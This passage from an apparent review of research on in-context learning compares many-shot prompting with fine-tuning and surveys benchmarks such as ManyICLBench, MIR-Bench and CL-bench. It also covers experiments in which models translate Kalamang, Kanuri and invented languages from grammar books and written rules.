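Looking up a similar message still takes skill, because the model has to recognize when two customers are describing the same problem in completely different words. But it learned to do that in training. The context adds only the bank's way of dividing messages into categories, which is close to the new pairing of familiar concepts that Pan and colleagues found with arbitrary labels.

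### The same examples used for training

A developer with a thousand labelled examples could also fine-tune the model on them instead of putting them in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama-2-7B, using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. The setup favoured fine-tuning, because they trained for 30 passes through the data and reported the best test score from any pass.

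When examples were relatively scarce, putting them in the context generally worked better than fine-tuning with LoRA. On most datasets LoRA never matched it, even with more examples than the context could hold. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than would fit in the context. On Clinic-150, which has the most categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat putting the same number of examples in the context.

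Xiao and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the comparison with LoRA on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. With about 3,000 examples, putting them in the context gave an average accuracy of 91%, and training with LoRA gave 83%. LoRA needed several times as much data to reach about the same accuracy on these tasks, getting 90% when trained on all the available examples, between 5,000 and 20,000 per dataset.

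Speed is the main argument for fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model doesn't have to attend to thousands of examples each time it answers. With 30,000 tokens of examples in a cache, Llama-2-7B took about four times as long per answer as its fine-tuned version. The newer Llama-3.1-8B, which has a more efficient form of attention, took only about 30% longer, even with 90,000 tokens. Preparing the cache was more than 200 times as fast as LoRA training. A bank that changes its categories every month might prefer the cache, while one that sorts millions of messages into the same categories would probably do better to fine-tune.

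Fine-tuning can also be combined with examples in the context. *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation* (2026) fine-tuned an open model with LoRA to translate from English into Efik, a Nigerian language. Adding examples to the context improved the translations further, even when the examples came from the same pool as the training data. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with five examples and no fine-tuning than the fine-tuned model did with 250. A model's earlier training mattered more here than fine-tuning or adding examples to the context.

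### Tasks where similarity is not enough

Look-up works for sorting messages because similar messages usually belong together. In mathematics, two problems about triangles can read almost alike and need completely different solutions. Zou and colleagues therefore tried to separate tasks that a model can solve by finding a similar example from tasks that require it to learn from all of them. For each task they ran the model twice, once without the 10% of examples least similar to the new case and once without the 10% most similar, and divided the first score by the second:

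sample learning ratio = score without the least similar / score without the most similar.

The ratio divides a model's score without the least similar examples by its score without the most similar ones. If those scores are 0.80 and 0.64, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.64 = 1.25, which means the similar examples matter more than the others. A ratio near 1 means similarity makes little or no difference. The ratio was averaged over seven prompt lengths, from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

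Classification tasks had high ratios. So did one reasoning task, naming a geometric shape from its drawing instructions, which is really classification too. Mathematics, summarisation, difficult science questions with explanations and most logic puzzles had ratios close to 1. Zou and colleagues put 5 "similar-sample" tasks and 11 "all-sample" tasks into a test called ManyICLBench and ran 12 models on it, all from 2024 or earlier. Two of the larger ones show the contrast:

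| Average score | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sample tasks, Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 78.5 | 65.6 |
| Similar-sample tasks, Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| All-sample tasks, Llama-3.1-70B | 53.3 | 56.4 | 54.4 | 18.6 |
| All-sample tasks, Qwen2-72B | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |

On similar-sample tasks, the best models did well up to 64,000 tokens, although several others began to decline after 32,000. On all-sample tasks, many models were already doing worse at 16,000 tokens. At 128,000, Llama-3.1-70B repeated itself in its solutions and made arithmetic errors that it had not made with shorter prompts.

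However, a ratio near 1 doesn't show that a task depends on all its examples, as the name "all-sample" suggests. A task also gets a ratio near 1 if the examples hardly matter, and the scores in the lower half of the table barely rise. For some of these tasks, Zou and colleagues found that new examples helped little more than copies of the old ones. The results show that models of 2024 could learn little from additional examples in these tasks, but they don't show that the examples contained much more to learn.

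*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tests models on problems where extra examples are informative. Each problem gives the model pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function and asks it to predict the output for a new input. Some functions are ambiguous until there are many pairs. Three hundred points on a curve, for instance, can show whether it is a parabola or part of a circle, which three points can't, and they may also reveal that the curve is cut off above a certain height. The benchmark uses 693 functions from introductory programming exercises, and 15 models were tested with 4 to 2,048 pairs. The best, OpenAI's o1-mini, stayed below 70% accuracy, and most models stopped improving at 256 pairs or fewer, well before their context windows were full.

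To find out why, Yan and colleagues gave five models 16 pairs and then lengthened the prompt with copies, either of one pair or of all 16. Prompts with new pairs did better than equally long prompts with copies, and the advantage grew with length at first, so the models were combining information from many pairs, though one of the five hardly benefited. The advantage shrank beyond 512 pairs. Copying all 16 pairs should have made each of them easier to find, but it generally worked no better than copying one. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models could find the relevant pairs but got distracted when they had to combine too many.

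The models also tolerated errors in the examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when up to one pair in eight was wrong, and in many cases it remained decent when three quarters were. A model that copied from the nearest example would have been wrong much more often. This is better evidence that the models were using a rule than anything in the classification experiments, but the rule may not have been new to them. The inputs were freshly generated, but the functions came from public exercises of a kind common in training data. As the pairs accumulated, a model may have been narrowing down which familiar function had produced them, as the Bayesian account would predict.

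### Worked solutions and reasoning models

The models in these experiments mostly answered straight away or after a short explanation. Newer reasoning models write out long intermediate steps first. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave both kinds of model up to 128 worked solutions to geometry problems, number theory problems and questions about detective stories. More solutions often made ordinary models worse, but reasoning models improved fairly steadily in mathematics. On geometry, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128, while its reasoning became 24% shorter. With its reasoning mode switched off, it scored only 65.8% with the same 128 solutions.

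Similarity between the examples and the new problem did not explain these gains. Chung and colleagues found that models did worse with solutions to the most similar questions than with solutions to the least similar ones, probably because similar questions often needed different methods. The order of the solutions also mattered more as more were added, whereas Bertsch and colleagues had found that order mattered less as examples were added for classification.

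Chung and colleagues argue that the models were learning procedures from the solutions. To test this, they kept every question and final answer but replaced all the solutions with a copy of the first one. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-14B's score from 73.1% to 70.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 67.0% to 65.8%, so the content of the solutions mattered, but not very much. Going from 16 to 128 examples improved Qwen3-8B by 9.4 points with the correct solutions and by 8.1 with the copied ones. Qwen3-14B gained 6.9 and 3.6 points. Much of the benefit must have come from something else, such as seeing more questions and answers.

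Another of their results suggests that the examples partly reminded the models of skills they already had. The models did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the correct solutions supplied with the dataset, even when their own solutions ended in a wrong answer. This advantage was smaller for stronger models. A model is unlikely to learn a new method from its own mistakes presented as correct, but seeing them might prompt it to work in a way that suits it.

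OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model in the experiment, gained little from extra examples in mathematics, scoring 76.0% on geometry with 16 solutions and 75.8% with 128. Rearranging 64 solutions so that each led smoothly to the next raised its score from 75.4% to 80.8%, but the same method made almost no difference with 128. On the detective stories, its score rose from 80.5% to 85.7% with more examples. GPT-5.2 probably already knew most of what it could learn from school geometry problems. If so, its flat geometry score is weak evidence of whether it could learn something unfamiliar.

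### Training a model to learn from many examples

Tables of numbers without headings are a good test of learning something unfamiliar, because general knowledge is of little use. In Dong, Zhang and colleagues' *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a model is given rows of numbers, each labelled with a category, and must assign categories to new rows. The tables come from fields such as finance, biology and medicine, but without column names, nothing indicates whether a number is a blood pressure or a bank balance.

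Dong and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-2.5-7B to do this. They generated about three million artificial tasks, each with its own random web of causes and effects, and trained the model to predict the missing categories from the labelled rows in its context. At first they had it imitate a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees, because the model learned poorly when it started on the raw tasks. They then tested it on real tables, without any further training:

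| Labelled rows | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Qwen-2.5-7B before training | GPT-5-mini | MachineLearningLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 55.3% | 59.1% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| 32 | 63.4% | 68.0% | 55.6% | 60.2% | 66.7% |
| 128 | 68.1% | 74.3% | 58.6% | 61.0% | 72.0% |
| 512 | 71.1% | 77.7% | 60.1% | 62.5% | 75.3% |

The nearest-neighbours method works purely by look-up, finding the eight labelled rows closest to the new one and predicting their most common label. With 512 rows, it scored almost 9 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which had barely improved after the first eight rows. The trained model scored about 4 points higher than nearest neighbours, so it was doing more than copying from the closest rows, and it came close to the random forest. It also improved with every increase in the number of rows and kept its general knowledge.

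After about 300 hours of training on 40 graphics processors, a seven-billion-weight network could make much better use of the same rows, so the poor results of GPT-5-mini and the original Qwen don't mark a limit of learning in context. The training changed the weights but used no real tables. It gave the model a general method for learning from rows of numbers, and the model still had to learn the pattern in each new table from the context. Dong and colleagues have so far done this only for tables, and leave other kinds of task to future work.

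## Learning to translate a language from a grammar book

A grammar book states the rules of a language and illustrates them with translated sentences, so a model that reads one could learn from the explanations as well as the examples. This could help speakers of the thousands of languages that have too little text to train an ordinary translation system. More than half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, according to *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024).

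### Kalamang and its grammar

The experiment works only with a language that the model did not learn in training. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues chose Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands in Indonesia, for their test, Machine Translation from One Book. Kalamang has about 200 speakers, and its first grammar came out only in 2022, so Aycock and colleagues assume that the models they tested had never seen it. Eline Visser, the linguist who wrote the grammar, also worked on the test.

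The grammar is about 500 pages long and contains more than 1,000 translated examples. The test also supplies a bilingual word list and a separate set of sentence pairs, 375 by the count in *Cartridges* (2025). For models that can't fit the whole book in context, it provides extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. The shorter extract contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list.

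Many of the book's examples come with a gloss, which gives the meaning or function of each part of each word. Aycock and colleagues reproduce one from Visser's grammar, which she translates as "The dog ate the fish, after he ate":

| Kalamang | Gloss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| bal | dog | dog |
| se | IAM | already |
| sor=at | fish=OBJ | fish, as the object of the verb |
| na | consume | eat |
| ma | 3SG | he, she or it |
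| se | IAM | already |
| nan=i | consume=PLNL | eat, linked to the next verb |
| koyet | finish | finish |

A reader with only a dictionary could tell that this sentence is about a dog, a fish and eating. The ending "at" shows that the fish is the object. Most readers would guess that anyway, but in a sentence about one man hitting another, they would need the ending to know who hit whom.

Researchers score translations automatically by comparing them with a reference translation. The usual measures, chrF and chrF++, score from 0 to 100 based on the character sequences that the two texts share. chrF++ also counts shared words and word pairs. A model that writes "sor" where the reference has "sorat" gets partial credit. This is reasonable for a language with many word endings, but a translation with the right words and poor grammar can also score fairly well.

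### The first results

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early history. Tanzer and colleagues reached 45.8 chrF from English into Kalamang using selected parts of the material, because the models of the time could not fit all of it in context. A human linguist doing the same task scored 57.0. In 2024, Google put the whole book into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 59.1. *True Zero-shot MT*, a post in the newsletter NLP News, then described this result as close to human level.

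Aycock and colleagues object that the test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy. The linguist, who was not fluent in Kalamang, may also have learned from the test sentences while translating them. The same linguist later rated both Gemini's translations and their own. Gemini's lead over the linguist could also be due to chance. When Shaw and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is more than that lead.

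The improvement from giving the model a whole book instead of no material was far too large to be chance, but these experiments could not show which part of the book caused it.

### Explanations and examples

Aycock and colleagues split the grammar into two parts. One contained the translated sentences, phrases and words, and the other the explanatory prose. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than the one in Google's experiment, and tested it on both sets of 50 sentences combined. The scores are in chrF++, and the token counts treat whole words and punctuation marks as tokens:

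| Material in the context | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentences with glosses | 22,700 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five retrieved examples per word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The grammar book's examples alone produced about 85% of the whole book's gain when translating into Kalamang, with less than a fifth of its text. They did slightly better than the whole book when translating into English. The book's explanations also helped, but less than a word list one-ninth as long, and the explanations also contain Kalamang words that a model could pick up.

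The best result for translating into Kalamang came from retrieval, in which a program looked up five similar examples for each word in the sentence. These examples took only 800 tokens on average. As with sorting customers' messages, a few similar examples provided most of the benefit.

The whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang. Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary. They counted how many distinct words from the test sentences appeared in each kind of prompt. The score rose linearly with this number, and the whole book's score was close to the line, so the extra words could account for anything its explanations added. Prompt length did not predict the score, although that comparison covered only the whole book and its two parts.

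Sentences with glosses scored within 0.7 points of the whole book, which Aycock and colleagues take as further evidence that explanations are unnecessary. But glosses are also a form of grammatical information. Without them, the same sentences scored only 26.6 for translation into Kalamang, so the glosses added about 7 points, though they made no real difference for translation into English. Glosses match each Kalamang word with an English one and label its endings, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

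Another comparison avoids this problem. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs without its explanations or glosses. This took about an hour on a single graphics processor. The model scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. Into English, it scored 28.6, almost 6 points behind Gemini.

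The book's explanations also added little once the model had enough sentences and words. Given the book's sentences, the word list and about 400 more sentence pairs, Gemini scored 40.7 translating into Kalamang and 46.6 into English. With the whole book instead of just its sentences, it scored 43.7 and 46.1, but the prompt used almost four times as many tokens.

Shaw and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4.1. It scored 17.4 chrF when translating into Kalamang without any material, 44.7 with the grammar, 56.7 with parallel sentences and 58.2 with both. The difference between the last two scores is well within the margin of error.

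### Languages the model already knew

Aycock and colleagues repeated the experiment with Nepali and with Guarani, a language of Paraguay. Gemini had some knowledge of both, and the test set was much larger, with 1,012 sentences per language:

| Material in the context | Into Nepali | From Nepali | Into Guarani | From Guarani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 65.2 | 26.6 | 41.3 |
| Explanations only | 41.8 | 64.5 | 19.3 | 34.5 |
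| Examples only | 42.5 | 64.9 | 25.8 | 41.8 |
| Whole book | 42.6 | 64.4 | 22.2 | 38.7 |
| Retrieved examples | 43.2 | 64.9 | 29.2 | 43.1 |

The Nepali book made almost no difference, but the explanations of Guarani lowered the scores by about 7 points in both translation directions. Long stretches of linguistic prose may have made the model worse at using what it had already learned.

*Back to School* (Hus and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on 16 languages with grammar books of up to a couple of hundred pages. Shaw and colleagues report that in all but three cases the model did better with only the dictionary and the parallel sentences than with the full book. Still, *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of such research, describes the translations from Chuvash, Dogri and Kalamang into English as almost usable when the model had both the dictionary and the book.

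### Grammar or vocabulary

Translation may be a poor test of grammatical knowledge, since a model can do fairly well just by choosing the right words. Aycock and colleagues therefore added two tasks that depend more directly on grammar.

In the first, Gemini had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a scrambled copy. When the only change was a swap of two neighbouring words, every kind of material raised accuracy by about 7 points, but the results stayed poor. In English, Gemini got nearly everything right. With heavier scrambling, accuracy was up to 18 points higher with the examples than with the explanations.

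The other task was to write the gloss for a sentence, given its translation. Gemini labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the examples, 40.1% with the whole book, and only 21.0% with the explanations, even though a linguist would consult those explanations to write a gloss.

The best results on both tasks came from adding to the examples a list of the language's general grammatical features, such as its word order, taken from a database. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammar if it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it, but the evidence for this is weak. In glossing, the list raised accuracy from 45.4% to 46.1%, a difference of a few word parts in a test of 97 sentences. A simple program that relied on how often each label occurred in the training examples reached 44.0%.

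Gemini therefore learned mostly vocabulary and phrases in context, along with some sense of word order from the examples. Its score rose as the material covered more of the words it needed, as we would expect if it were looking words up. Giving a model more of the book did not reliably help either. According to Meta's *Llama 4* page, Llama 4 Maverick scored 54.0 chrF translating into Kalamang with half the book and 50.8 with all of it.

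Falsifying the rules would be a more direct check, but Aycock and colleagues only removed parts of the book. Since removing the explanations reduced translation quality only slightly, false explanations would probably have done little harm.

A more recent experiment with small models also points to the importance of vocabulary. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a four-billion-weight model to translate using dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages, then tested them on Kalamang, a language not used in training. Removing the dictionary lowered the score for translation into Kalamang by 8.4 points, removing the sentence pairs lowered it by 7.3, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by only 1.5.

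### Harder sentences in Kanuri

If a model has learned to translate, it should also be able to translate sentences unlike those in the book. Shaw and colleagues tested this with Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers, mainly in Nigeria, Niger, Chad and Cameroon, but very little text online. They scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 that had no digital edition, so GPT-4.1 had probably not seen it in training. The book is more than 300,000 tokens long and contains 2,001 sentence pairs.

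They also wrote new English sentences, more complex than a grammar's example sentences. One set used words from a Kanuri dictionary, and the other used terms from a glossary for health and humanitarian workers. Native speakers translated both sets. Whenever GPT-4.1 received other material, it also received the dictionary or glossary. A linguist who did not know Kanuri translated 102 sentences from the dictionary set using the same grammar and dictionary.

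Native speakers then compared the results with human translations, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural sentence in each pair. To judge accuracy, other native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. On both scales, 100 means that the evaluators could not tell the translation from a native speaker's:

| Test set and material | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
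|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, no material | 13.6 | – | – |
| Dictionary, whole grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Dictionary, sentence pairs | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Dictionary, human linguist | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |
| Humanitarian, no material | 16.0 | – | – |
| Humanitarian, whole grammar | 23.4 | 6.9 | 35.3 |
| Humanitarian, sentence pairs | 24.3 | 8.8 | 35.3 |

Even the best of these scores is less than half of GPT-4.1's score on Kalamang. Both the languages and the sentences differ. On simple Kanuri sentences from a language course, GPT-4.1 reached 32.6 with the sentence pairs. The high Kalamang scores are therefore probably due in good part to short, easy sentences.

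Some of the Kanuri translations failed completely. One was supposed to advise people to keep away from anyone shouting in public, but when translated back into English, it read that whoever investigates where meetings take place should always be informed. The model got the meaning right more often than it produced natural Kanuri, as one would expect if it had learned words but little grammar.

The whole grammar did no better than the sentence pairs on either set, though most of the differences are too small to show that it did harm. Shaw and colleagues had expected the grammar to help most with the humanitarian sentences, because the book's examples rarely covered their subject, and rules should help a model build a sentence when it has no similar one to copy.

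With the grammar, a dictionary and a careful procedure for each sentence, the linguist did about as well as GPT-4.1, which complicates the comparison with human learners. Both may have had difficulty translating partly because a reference grammar, which linguists write to describe a language rather than teach it, leaves out much of what a translator needs. A test of one linguist on 102 sentences is too small to show how much of that difficulty this explains.

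### Analysing the sentence for the model

To apply a rule from a grammar book, a model first has to identify the construction that the rule describes in the sentence. Two studies from 2026 did this step for the model using Universal Dependencies, a standard way of recording each word's part of speech, its grammatical features and the word it depends on grammatically.

In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two prompts on Xibe, spoken by about 30,000 people in north-west China, and Chintang, spoken by about 5,000 in Nepal. Both prompts included dictionary entries and the same grammar rules, chosen to fit the sentence. One only listed the rules, while the other used them to analyse the sentence step by step, joining small groups of words into larger ones, and left blanks for the model to fill in with the meaning of each group.

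The step-by-step version helped most models, especially with Chintang, where one version of Google's Gemma 4 gained 11.9 chrF points. The gains for Xibe were smaller, and the smallest model had mixed results. Since the rules were the same, the models must have had trouble applying them to the sentence. Pei and colleagues also trained models to write such analyses themselves. The models learned the format but made many errors, and their translations improved less.

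These analyses came from annotations by linguists, which most languages lack. Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026), in *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, tried automatic analyses instead. They trained simple parsers, programs that work out the structure of a sentence, on small collections of annotated text in five languages: Beja, Chintang, Chukchi, Coptic and Xibe. They then gave the parsers' output and dictionary entries to GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

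The dictionary entries brought the largest gain, but adding an analysis improved the translations in every language, even though the parsers often made mistakes. In Chukchi, they correctly linked and labelled only 44% of the words. Annotations by linguists helped more than the parsers' analyses did.

The linguists' analysis helped the models recover grammatical meaning that they missed with dictionary entries alone. A Chintang sentence means "Kalpana pulls out people's hair!" With only dictionary entries, Qwen3.5 produced "Pull out Kalpana's hair!", which has the right words but makes Kalpana the victim. With the analysis, it wrote "Kalpana is pulling out my hair!" Without the analysis, GPT-5.6 Terra translated a report that some people had not spoken for a while as "Please speak for a moment." The analysis restored the subject, the negation and the fact that the speaker was passing on hearsay.

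Grammar is therefore useful for translation, and models can use it when someone has already worked out how it applies. Gemini did not benefit from 81,300 tokens of explanation in the Kalamang experiments, but the explanations may still have contained useful information. Gemini probably could not use a general description to analyze a particular sentence, as someone who has learned the grammar can.

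### Turning the book into training data

Another option is to use the grammar to write more examples. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, built a program that extracts sentences, words and rules from a grammar book. It then has Gemini 2.5 Flash replace a word in one of the sentences and adjust the new sentence to follow the relevant rules. This produced about 1,900 to 7,660 new sentences from 400 existing ones.

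They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on these sentences and tested it on translation into English from Kalamang, Tuatschin (a Romansh dialect from Switzerland) and Mandan (a Native American language). For each language they tried 32 versions of the training data, and compared the results with fine-tuning on the book's own sentences and with placing sections of the grammar in the context. The scores are in chrF++:

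| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No material | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Grammar sections in the context | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the book's sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned on new sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuned on new sentences, best version | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

The context beat even the best fine-tuned model by more than 6 points for Kalamang, but fine-tuning worked better for the other two languages. The best versions make the method look stronger than it is, because the researchers picked them by their test scores. On average, the new sentences worked better than the book's own only for Kalamang.

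Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar in the context helps most when the model knows nothing of the language beforehand. This fits the result for Tuatschin, which resembles other Romansh dialects that were probably in the model's training data, but not the result for Mandan, where the model started with the lowest score and hardly improved. Vocabulary may be a better explanation. The Kalamang grammar yielded more than 2,500 dictionary entries, while the Mandan grammar had no glossary. Mandan also packs much of a sentence into single long words, which are harder to match with examples.

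### Has Kalamang entered the training data?

Visser's grammar is free to download, so models built since 2022 may well have been trained on it. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), a report on its own model, the Chinese company MiniMax said it suspected that rival models had been trained on Kalamang material. If they had, a high score with the book in context could partly reflect what a model memorized in training.

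So far, models translating without help have shown no sign of having memorised Visser's grammar. In tests by Ravikumar and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored only 12.0 chrF++ when translating from Kalamang into English, barely more than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 500 test sentences and their correct translations came from the grammar, so a model that had memorised it should have done much better.

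This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can't translate Kalamang unaided. It is weaker evidence that the model never saw the language, because Golchin and colleagues found that examples in the context can bring out memorised data. This doubt applies less to the Kanuri experiment, because its grammar had never been online. The sentence pairs and dictionary raised GPT-4.1's score on the dictionary sentences by only 5.6 points, but this was a real gain from material that was probably new to the model.

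Most of the results with entire grammar books come from models of 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Aycock and colleagues required Gemini 1.5 Flash to give its translation on the first line of its answer, so it could not work through the grammar first. Reasoning models can, but that may not be enough. Pei and colleagues report that in earlier work on Manchu, asking models to reason step by step about the grammar made their translations worse. In 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra still benefited from the parsers' analyses, but Thronson and colleagues did not give it any grammar books, so it is unknown whether it could have worked out those analyses from the rules.

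## Learning from written rules and invented knowledge

A grammar book mixes rules with examples, so it is hard to tell which a model has learned from. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, avoided this problem by inventing pairs of languages and having models translate between them using only the rules, with no example translations.

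### Translating between invented languages

A synchronous context-free grammar builds the same sentence in two languages at once. Each rule gives two versions of one step, first for the language to translate from and then for the language to translate into. A tiny grammar might have three rules for building sentences:

1. Sentence → ⟨Noun Action, Noun Action⟩
2. Action → ⟨Verb Noun, Noun Verb⟩
3. Action → ⟨Verb ko Sentence, Sentence ne Verb⟩

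It also needs a vocabulary. In this example, the nouns are ⟨lam, tor⟩ and ⟨bek, sud⟩, and the verbs are ⟨pim, gar⟩ and ⟨dos, ful⟩. The words have no meaning, but it may help to read "lam" as "dog", "bek" as "cat", "pim" as "sees", "dos" as "knows" and "ko" as "that".

Rule 1 splits "lam pim bek" into the noun "lam" and the action "pim bek". The noun translates to "tor". Rule 2 reverses the order inside the action, so "pim bek" becomes "sud gar", and the whole translation is "tor sud gar". Replacing each word in turn would have given the wrong translation, "tor gar sud".

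A longer sentence is "lam dos ko bek pim lam", or "dog knows that cat sees dog". Rule 3 applies because the action contains another sentence. That inner sentence, "bek pim lam", becomes "sud tor gar". Rule 3 then adds "ne" and the outer verb, which gives "tor sud tor gar ne ful". The outer verb has moved from second place to the end. With more nested clauses, a translator has to keep track of several verbs before placing them.

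Petty and colleagues generated grammars of this kind with 25 to almost 10,000 rules, counting every pair of words as a rule. The sentences had 3 to 50 words, and the long ones contained clauses within clauses. A program made up the vocabulary, so the languages could not have been in any model's training data. The researchers tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three of Google's Gemma 3, and counted a translation as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

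GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were nearly perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences, so they could apply stated rules without any examples. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards the several thousand rules that a human language would need. It fell less steeply as sentences got longer, with a noticeable drop beyond 20 words.

GPT-5's errors mostly involved words. It often chose the wrong word from the target language, left a word untranslated, or omitted one. Sometimes it made up words that belonged to neither language, especially when the target language used an unfamiliar script. Changing the word order of the target language made almost no difference, even when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages.

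This is almost the reverse of the Kalamang result, where Gemini learned words from the grammar book but little grammar. The two studies used different models and different kinds of rules. Visser's explanations are prose about a real language, and a reader has to work out when each one applies. The artificial rules are explicit and have no exceptions, so Petty and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well models can apply grammatical rules. A grammar with thousands of rules presumably consists mostly of word pairs, so the decline as the grammar grows may come more from trouble finding the right word in a long list than from trouble applying rules.

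Two other results are harder to explain by the length of the list. Models did worst when verbs changed their endings to match the subject in the target language but not in the source language. Petty and colleagues accepted any of the possible endings, so choosing the wrong one can't explain the drop. Scores also fell when the target language used Cyrillic instead of Latin letters, and fell further with Hebrew letters. With Hebrew letters and vowel marks, no translation was correct, even for the shortest sentences. The rules were equally hard in every script, so the models must have struggled to copy and write the characters.

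Rare patterns did cause problems in an earlier experiment. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, had models rewrite English sentences to fit invented grammars. For example, in a language that puts the verb first, "the cat caught the fish" becomes "caught the cat the fish". Abilities varied widely between models, and common grammatical patterns were easier than rare ones. The specifications used linguists' terms, such as "ergative" for a way of marking subjects, so models had to rely on what they had learned about those terms in training. They had probably learned more about the features that linguists discuss most. Petty and colleagues spelled out every pattern in the rules, so their models relied less on such prior learning.

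### Invented laws, games and data

Dou and colleagues tested a much wider range of written knowledge with CL-bench. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, which average about 10,400 tokens. Experts spent around 20 hours preparing each context. In about half the tasks, the model has to build on its answers to earlier tasks.

The tasks fall into four categories. Some require specialist knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country, which the model must use to decide a case. Others supply a system of rules, such as an invented game or programming language. A third group gives the model procedures to follow, such as those in a product manual. In the last category, empirical discovery and simulation, the context contains data or a simulated environment, and the model has to find the pattern behind it. One of these tasks involves measurements of electrons spiralling through a magnetic field.

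The experts wrote 31,607 yes-or-no criteria, about 17 per task, which GPT-5.1 used to judge the answers. Human annotators who checked 100 of its judgements agreed with more than 90% of them. According to Epoch AI's description of the test, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, so the scores may understate the quality of the answers. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each of 17 criteria would solve only about 24% of the tasks (0.92¹⁷).

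None of the ten models tested at launch in February 2026 did better than that. Their average was 17.2%, and these were the results for five of them:

| Tasks solved | All | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 25.3% | 23.7% | 23.8% | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 23.7% | 19.0% | 22.6% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.4% | 11.7% |
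| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 15.5% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 13.6% | 13.8% | 14.2% | 8.0% |

Progress was slow in the following months. By late May, GPT-5.4 led the leaderboard with 27.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.8%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In July, the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported Tencent's figures of 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for Tencent's own Hy3 in *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026).

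Discovery and simulation was the hardest category for every model at launch. Dou and colleagues attribute this to models having to infer a law instead of applying one stated in the context. The detailed scores only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks with experimental data, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%, which is better than either did overall. Tasks with observational data, where GPT-5.1 solved 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%, lowered the category's results. The category also has the longest contexts, at 16,700 tokens on average, and every model whose scores Dou and colleagues broke down by length did worse with longer inputs.

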